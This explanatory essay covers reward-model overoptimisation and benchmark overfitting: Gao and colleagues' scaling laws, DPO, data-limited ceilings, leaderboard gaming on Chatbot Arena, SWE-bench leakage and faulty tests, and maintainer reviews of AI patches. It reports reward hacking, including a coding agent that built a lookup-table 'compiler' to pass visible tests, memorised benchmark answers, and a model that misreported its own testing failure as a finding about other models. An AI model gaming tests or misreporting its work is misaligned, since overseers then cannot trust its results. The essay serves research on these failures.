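The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. Gao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The training data recorded only which answer was preferred, as it would if human raters had compared the answers.

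They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning (with no penalty on K). Under both methods, M kept rising, while U rose at first and then fell.

### Two fitted curves

Let d = √K, and measure U from the starting model's average. The curves that fitted best were:

Best-of-n: average U = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: average U = d(a − b log d)

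The positive constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They settled on the first using searches of up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it on new searches of up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where it predicted the results well.

The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where K is a²/(4b²) and U is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mislabels a/(2b), the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) U returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where K is four times its value at the peak.

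The reinforcement-learning curve has slope a − b − b log d. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where U = bd. It returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), where K is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

The next table uses invented constants to show the best-of-n curve at work, with a = 0.8 in both columns:

| n | K (nats) | U if b = 0.2 | U if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
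| 147 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.53 | 1.53 |

With b = 0.2, U peaks at n = 147, and raising n to almost seven times that value lowers U by only 0.04. The loss is small because K grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, K grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. If the fitted curve held that far, U would return to its starting value after 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

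Unless the gold scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the second formula cannot be right for very small d. Its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which the earlier √(2K) bound rules out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but the alternatives they tried either fitted worse or needed an extra constant.

They also warn against using K to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more K than best-of-n to produce the same rise or fall in U. K counts every change in the model's behaviour, including changes that affect neither M nor U. When U is plotted against M instead of K, the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between M and U and later reaches a higher peak in U.

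### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have a large effect because b appears in an exponent. With a = 0.8, for example, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 7.4 to 28 nats and raises its height from 1.09 to 1.59.

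More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and a single pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher U and gained less, but U peaked at almost the same K for both, and the gap between M and U was almost the same. This suggests that the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner, but a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger policies.

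The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of what fresh data is worth. Suppose a developer stops k times at equal distances, collects new comparisons and trains a new proxy each time. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, U after a total distance d is

d(a − b log d + b log k)

The gain from refreshing is bd log k. Under this formula, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. The peak cannot keep rising with k indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

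### The same shape without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Solving the reweighting rule for M gives β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, so any trained model π implies a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods adjust the model until its implied reward agrees with people's comparisons.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. For U they used the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

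U again rose and then fell as K increased. Runs with loose limits on K typically did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in K, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, did about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the rise and fall of U is better established than the exact equation for it.

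Among models of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy on preference pairs did not predict U. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the starting model gives those two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. This includes a policy that gives them 50% each and one that gives them 1% each and the remaining 98% to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

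### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has a utility drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p. The developer has C comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their utilities or of the prompt to come. Whatever proxy the developer builds from them, a policy at distance K from the starting one can raise average U by at most

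σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pC)})

The proof bounds the gain twice, first by K and then by C.

The bound by K rests on a general inequality. For any function f, the average of f under the optimised distribution is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the base distribution. Take f to be t times the gain in U, for some t > 0. The base policy knows nothing about utility, so the gain is normal with mean 0 under it, and the logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

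average gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the bound by C, note that C comparisons involve at most 2C responses. The data reveal nothing about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the response with the highest utility among those that are both compared and suitable for the prompt, and there are at most 2pC of these on average. The exponential of t times the largest gain cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials for all of them, plus 1 for the option of gaining nothing. Averaging and taking logarithms gives

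average gain ≤ log(1 + 2pC)/t + tσ²/2

Choosing the best t turns this into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pC)).

If p is 0.01, the ceiling with 600 comparisons stops rising at 2.6 nats (about best-of-34), where it is 2.3 standard deviations of U. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, it stops rising at 8.7 nats (about best-of-16,000), where it is 4.2 standard deviations, so the attainable gain less than doubles.

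Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this ceiling by comparing every pair within a fixed set of about √(2C) responses. This yields roughly σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2C))}) when both terms are large. Taking the square root of C halves its logarithm, so the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2.

#### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

To test the predicted dependence on C, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter chatbot wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons, 300 per prompt. For each proxy, they searched 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average U at any n. They then fitted straight lines to this peak as a function of √log C, log C, √C and C. The table gives the share of variance explained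 (R²) for some of the fits.

| Proxy and labels | Method | √log C | log C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 4 billion, exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

For the smallest proxy, √log C and log C fit almost equally well, and with noisy labels log C fits slightly better. The two are hard to distinguish because log C only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6. Plotted against log C over that range, √log C departs from a straight line by at most 4% of its total rise. With exact labels, √log C fits the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. The results rule out growth in proportion to C or √C much more firmly. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, those fits explained 57% and 80% of the variance, respectively.

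In the noisy condition, random draws reversed about a third of the labels, most often on close calls. The fits became looser, which Aouad and colleagues attribute to needing more comparisons to average out the noise.

The high R² makes the match between theory and experiment look more direct than it is. The gold scores examined for individual prompts were not normally distributed, and all four examples were skewed towards low scores. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, but none of the test responses were in the proxy's training data. A "response" in the theory must therefore stand for something like a type of response. The experiment also increased C by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so it cannot separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

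### Why the curves bend down

If the error ξ is independent of U and both are normal, reweighting raises average U by √2 · ρ · d standard deviations, which is linear in d, with a positive and b equal to zero. More generally, average U can't fall as selection tightens if the error is independent of U and the logarithm of its density is concave. The measured curves do fall, so the error can't meet both conditions.

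The ceiling derived by Aouad and colleagues does not explain the fall either, because that ceiling levels off and never drops. Their proof uses the best possible proxy, which scores each response at its expected utility given the data. For such a proxy, the average M of any policy chosen from the data equals its average U, so allowing more K cannot lower average U. A falling curve means that the reward model scores its top-ranked responses higher than the comparisons justify.

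Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn, and so most of b, to the proxy failing outside its training distribution, as in the earlier example of a score that kept rising with length. Kwa and colleagues favour a different explanation, dependence between the proxy's error and the true utility.

These explanations are compatible. If tails are light, U can fall only if the error depends on U, and poor coverage is one reason a trained model's error would depend on it. But poor coverage is not enough by itself. If a reward model made large errors on unfamiliar responses, and those responses were as good as any others, selecting them would at worst bring U back to its average. U falls below that average if unfamiliar responses are also worse, as strange answers to ordinary questions tend to be. Errors are then largest where utility is low, as in the earlier pool where bad candidates had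 twice the error of good ones.

Several findings support the account based on coverage. The gold model labelled every comparison exactly, so the proxies' errors could come only from limited data, limited capacity or imperfect training. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more data reduced the damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains models on scores from written grading criteria, found the greatest damage on questions unlike the training set. After training on medical questions, U on a harder medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28%, while M rose to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, U fell 22 points from its peak.

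The account fits reinforcement learning better than best-of-n. Reinforcement learning can produce text that the starting model would almost never write. Best-of-n returns only responses sampled from the starting model, and the proxies' training examples were also ordinary samples from a policy. The highest-scoring of 60,000 responses is rare, but it is drawn from the same distribution as the rest. For best-of-n, it is more exact to say that the error depends on utility among rare responses.

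Heavy-tailed independent error could also make U rise and then fall, and nobody has measured the tails of the proxies that Gao and colleagues used. Only a drop in U below its starting value, like the one Gui and colleagues found in programming tasks, would rule out this explanation.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which U can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

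### Answers that can be checked

When questions have known answers, researchers can measure U without a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. M was their own formula, which rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. U was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

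M rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while U stayed near zero. Over the second half of training, M averaged 1.02 and U averaged 0.03. Yet the share of 320 test questions answered correctly fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

U fell only slightly because the model had been close to guessing from the start. Before training, it got 50% of questions right and 40% wrong, for a U of 0.10. Afterwards, it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for a U of about 0.03, and left the rest unanswered. A lawyer who wants an answer would call that a collapse, so whether the result counts as a plateau or as harm depends on how U scores unanswered questions.

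The token limit may be the cause. The model had to put its answer last, within 256 tokens, and the formula kept rewarding length past that limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many answers were probably cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet distinguish this from a learned habit of not committing to an answer, but that a test with a higher limit would. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, but that figure is based on only about 35 answers.

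Hidden tests are another way to measure U. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Each visible test checks one feature, and M is the share of these tests that a program passes. U is the share it passes of the hidden tests, which combine the same features as a real user would. The specification requires everything the hidden tests check, and a reference program passes both sets.

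Almost every agent came close to a perfect M, but U varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between M and U was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table.

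More search did not close the gap, and it widened in several settings. This is evidence that M and U diverged further, but it does not by itself establish that U fell. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove reward hacking. An agent may lack the skill to make the features work together, and the weaker models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments did have larger gaps.

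### What a gold model cannot show

Call the gold model's score G. The error of a proxy then has two parts:

M − U = (M − G) + (G − U)

Experiments with a gold model measure only the first part, the gap between the proxy and G. A proxy that copied G perfectly would show no overoptimisation, however badly G reflected what people want. If G were the earlier score that rises with length, optimising a perfect copy of it would keep raising G while the answers filled with padding. When the proxy and the gold model share a fault, the measured curve therefore peaks later than true utility does. It can also peak too early, because a gold model may wrongly penalise optimised text that people would like.

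In an example from Gao and colleagues, the gold model scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the search returned the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it returned a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

Gao and colleagues name this second source of error as their main limitation. Raters may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, and the experiment cannot detect when this happens. The researchers add that reward models may resemble one another, so results with a gold model might not apply to people.

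Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models on the verdicts of language-model judges. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. On such stories, judges that reasoned before deciding matched the gold judge more often than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced the story-writing model that the gold judge rated higher. With one reasoning judge, the story-writing model's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. A model trained with the same judge before that judge had any special training reached 542.

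Raychev and colleagues stress that these ratings do not measure human judgements of quality. Like the judges that came out ahead, the gold judge answers immediately and was trained in the same way, so part of their advantage may come from sharing its preferences. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

Direct checks against human judgement are rare and small. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the authors compared 200 responses from a model in training with reference answers. One preferred the model's response in 70.0% of cases, the other in 71.5%, and an automated judge in 68.5%. On individual pairs, each person agreed with the judge about 75% of the time and with the other person 78%. This supports using the judge to estimate average preference rates. But the 200 responses came from all stages of training, and from a method designed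 to prevent reward hacking, so the check gives little information about heavily optimised text, where a judge is most likely to fail.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people in one large dataset had rated identical content at every point on the scale, and suggests that raters may have no real preference about routine responses. If so, a gold model trained on the ratings would assign precise scores to differences between those responses that nobody cares about.

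## Benchmark accuracy under repeated selection

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and M is the share of them that a model gets right. U is the share of the real work that the model would do acceptably. Between the two lies A, the share the model would get right on fresh questions that someone wrote in the same way as the benchmark's. The error then has three parts:

M − U = sampling error + leakage + task gap

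Sampling error is the effect of chance on which questions the benchmark contains. Leakage is what a model gains because it or its developers have already seen those questions. Together they make up M − A. The task gap is A − U, the difference between doing well on questions of this kind and doing the work well. Testing on fresh questions can reveal sampling error and leakage but not the task gap, because it only measures A.

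### The best of k scores

Suppose a team tests k equally good models on N questions and reports the highest score. The optimizer's curse makes this score too high on average, and the excess has a simple upper bound.

A score is an average of N zeros and ones. For such an average, a standard lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits the average of exp(sξ) to at most exp(s²/(8N)), for every s > 0. Adding this up over the k models, as in the earlier proof of a ceiling set by the number of comparisons, gives

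average overstatement ≤ (ln k)/s + s/(8N)

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(8N ln k), where it equals

√(ln k / (2N))

For 1,000 models and 1,000 questions, the bound is 5.9 percentage points. Testing a million models raises it only to 8.3 points, while using 10,000 questions instead lowers it to 1.9.

The bound holds for any true accuracy, so it is usually too pessimistic. If every model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of a score is 0.95 points. The highest of 1,000 independent normal errors averages 3.24 standard errors, so the top score overstates true accuracy by about 3.1 points on average.

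Picking the best-scoring model overstates its accuracy less when the candidates make the same mistakes. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, one is right and the other wrong on 18% of questions. If this happens on only 4% of questions in a 1,000-question test, the sampling error that the two scores don't share has a standard deviation of 0.45 points, and the best score among 1,000 such models overstates that model's accuracy by about 1.4 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that well-known image classifiers agree far more than their accuracies alone would imply.

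Sampling error also has a very light tail. The chance that a score is too high by x or more is at most exp(−2Nx²), which is about one in 500 million for 10 points on 1,000 questions. The standard error is slightly larger for weaker models, at 1.45 points for 70% accuracy, but a 70% model would still have to score almost 14 standard errors above its true accuracy to match a 90% one. Sampling error therefore acts much like the independent normal error described earlier and gives no reason to expect stricter selection to pick worse models.

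### Testing, changing and testing again

That calculation assumes the team chooses its k models before seeing any scores. Developers usually look at a score, change the model and test again, which can inflate benchmark accuracy much more.

In a contest with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a contestant can submit a random list of answers without reading the questions and learn the list's score. If the score is below 50%, the contestant flips every answer. Each resulting list is right on about 51.3% of the questions, on average. After many such lists, the contestant submits the majority answer to each question.

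| Random lists scored | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% |

On fresh questions, every entry in this table would be 50%. With 1,000 lists, the majority vote's measured accuracy is 29 points too high, about five times the bound for fixed models.

The bound fails because it has to cover every model the contestant might have submitted. Each score can take N + 1 values, so k scores can lead to as many as (N + 1)ᵏ different final models. Replacing k by that number turns ln k into k ln(N + 1). With ten rounds on 1,000 questions, the bound rises from 3.4 to 18.6 points. With a few hundred rounds, it exceeds 100 points and is useless.

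*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how an organiser can limit overfitting to held-out data. The organiser compares a model's accuracy on the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures roughly agree, the contestant sees only the training figure. Otherwise, the contestant sees the held-out figure with random noise added. Related results show that noise of this kind raises the number of adaptive questions an organiser can safely answer using a test set of N examples from roughly N to roughly N².

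A leaderboard can get by with less, because it only has to be right about each team's best entry. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose an algorithm that uses this. It announces a new score only when an entry beats the team's previous best by some margin η, and otherwise repeats the old one. A score can improve at most 1/η times, so the possible histories number at most about (k/η) to the power 1/η. Putting this into the bound and setting the error equal to η gives

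η³ ≈ ln(k/η) / (2N)

For 1,000 entries and 1,000 questions, η is about 16 points. This guarantee is weak, but it holds even when contestants attack the leaderboard, and η barely changes if they submit ten times as many entries. With 100,000 questions, η falls to about 4 points. Blum and Hardt also report that the Ladder worked well on real entries from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions.

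A contestant with several accounts can partly evade this protection. Ignoring logarithmic factors, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed to keep the error below ε is proportional to the number of accounts and to 1/ε³. For a test set of fixed size, multiplying the number of accounts by eight therefore doubles the error.

### What happened when researchers wrote new tests

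By the late 2010s, thousands of researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets, so there was good reason to fear that some of their progress was not real. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The new sets had about 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

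On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If the gains had come from repeated testing, later improvements on the old test should have carried over less and less. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images in the new tests.

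In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of the ImageNet drop to the way the images were matched. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by how often human labellers agreed with the label, but had estimated that rate from only a few labellers per image. Choosing images by a noisy estimate causes regression to the mean, so the new images were less clear than they seemed. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

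Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the contest, and their scores on the other part, used only once, decide the winner. Both parts usually come from the same source, so a difference in difficulty is less of a problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, because the hidden part decides the winner, Kaggle contestants have a reason to avoid overfitting that developers who publish scores on a public benchmark don't have.

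Language models brought a different risk, because their training data may contain the test. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that has been public since 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 13 percentage points in the first version of the study and up to 8 in the revised one, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a loss of 8 points is far too large to be due to chance. It is also enough to drop a model below others that had scored several points lower on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems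 word for word tended to lose more, which points to memorisation.

These studies tested older models on tests that are now easy. They show that reusing the same tests for years did surprisingly little harm in image recognition, although the adaptive bounds allowed for severe harm. They provide much less evidence about benchmarks whose answers are on the internet.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

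Chatbot Arena was meant to avoid the problems of a fixed test. Its users write their own prompts, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard gives each model i a strength π_i, chosen so that model i beats model j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). It reports these strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard. This is a best-of-n search in which M is the score computed from users' votes.

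Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, measured the effect of luck by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

A gap of 17 points between identical models could easily arise by chance, because the margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then score about 21 points above its true strength. That is enough to move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard, but it means winning only 53% of votes against an equal opponent.

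The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, though its figures conflict. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20. Even a 50-point gain requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, so noise of the size seen in the real experiment could explain only part of it. The rest would have to come from real differences in how much users prefer each version, and it is not an error to select for those.

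The Arena's operators made much the same point in their reply. They compared the simulation to complaining that the best shooter in a basketball league scores above the league's average. They also wrote that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every provider. Their reply addresses the claim that the winning scores are meaningless better than the claim that the process is unfair. A company with 27 attempts can still overtake a company with a slightly better range of models but only one attempt. If voting continues after release, the part of the lead due to luck will fade, but the part that came from having more versions to choose from will remain.

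Access to the Arena's prompts is a separate advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data. To measure how much this data helps, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix, and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. As a check, they also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

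| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The operators objected that a language model judged these answers, so the result doesn't establish a gain in human votes. The objection is fair regarding the size of the effect. MMLU is also a narrow check, since a model might learn to give more helpful answers without learning more facts.

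Part of the gain may be leakage, because 7.3% of Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But if the overlap with ArenaHard was similar, it could not explain a win rate that more than doubled. The model had mostly learned what Arena users ask and like, which would help it just as much on fresh Arena prompts. Learning this raises A without necessarily raising U, so it belongs to the task gap. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about models that fit the formats and subjects popular on the Arena.

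### Adapting to a known metric

Hennessy and Goodhart's model of gaming helps explain when such adaptation changes the ranking. A weight of b on some input inflates the score by b²/c, where c is larger for inputs that are harder to alter. If c is the same for every developer, all scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and subtracting a constant corrects the scores. If one developer's c is a quarter of another's, its score is inflated four times as much. Unequal access to Arena data is one such difference in c.

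With several inputs, the inflation is the sum of b²/c over all of them, so spreading the weight reduces it. One benchmark with a weight of 1 is inflated by 1/c, while an index of ten benchmarks with a weight of 0.1 each is inflated by 10 × 0.01/c, or a tenth as much. This reduction disappears if the same trick works on all ten, as it might if they were all multiple-choice tests. Hennessy and Goodhart connect the result to ridge regression, a common way of fitting prediction models. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which here also penalises gaming.

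A statistician can choose weights that account for gaming. For each set of weights under consideration, the statistician works out how people would alter their data in response, then keeps the set that predicts best on the altered data. This requires knowing how much effort or money the alterations would take, and someone who runs a benchmark seldom knows that about a developer training for it.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

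The most detailed 2026 evidence of leakage concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report, edits the code and passes if hidden tests succeed. The problems and the programmers' original solutions are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 had the original solution, a separate check made sure it had not given away the answer. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and exact fix when given little more than the problem's identification number.

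Recall of some problems does not show how many points leakage adds, and OpenAI gives no total. It reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

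These problems were almost impossible because their tests were faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed. OpenAI's engineers examined the 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Those make up 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flaws in the rest. A model that relied only on what it was given would therefore probably score at most about 84%, barely above the best score at the time.

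The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI may also gain from retiring a benchmark on which rivals looked strong. But the audit found leakage in OpenAI's own model too, and anyone can compare the published examples with the public solutions.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Reviewers had judged 249 of the tasks broken, and a more cautious review, assisted by AI agents, had found 200 broken.

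If 200 tasks are broken, 72.6% are sound, so a score of 80.3% includes at least 7.7 points from broken tasks. If 249 are broken, it includes at least 14.4 points. Some of these passes may be legitimate, since a correct solution can happen to satisfy an overly strict test. Others may come from tests that accept incomplete work, the main problem the human reviewers found in 9.4% of all tasks.

Such faults also occur outside coding. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed, and four had too little published information to judge.

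### Code that passes and code that people accept

Even perfect tests would not remove the task gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap for SWE-bench Verified by having four maintainers from three of its software projects review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers were not told who had written the changes. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

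The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which their projects had once accepted. They accepted only 68% this time, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The share of problems with an acceptable solution was 35 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

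Some of the models' patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had a single attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after comments. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the problems.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, M, the share of problems on which the model passed the tests, rose from about 54% to about 63%, while U, the share that maintainers would accept, hardly changed. Most of the new passes were working code of poor quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved the quality. Over the whole period U also rose, but apparently more slowly than M. The difference was 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5, and it shrank to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1 when METR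 left out GPT-5, which had not led the benchmark at its release. There is strong evidence for a constant gap between M and U but only weak evidence for a widening one.

METR found only one problem in 27 where the tests had rejected a change that a maintainer would accept, while OpenAI found flaws in most of the problems it audited. Both findings can be right because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests. It also asked whether a solution worked, a lower standard than whether a maintainer would accept it. The same benchmark can thus be too strict about details that don't matter and too lenient about code quality.

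### Benchmark scores and office work

Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on a wider range of work, using tasks from its own office such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its staff grade the results against the standard they expect of an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% in October 2026, though every piece of work would still have needed correction. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented the failures as a finding about those models. Epoch had also dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing tasks once a model masters them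 keeps the test useful, but it means that 65% understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

The same two models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists their scores as 166 and 164.

A model can rank high on the index and still be unable to do the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's tasks. None of the six, including the two that led the index, met the standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues say one reason for such results is that benchmarks often measure progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people.

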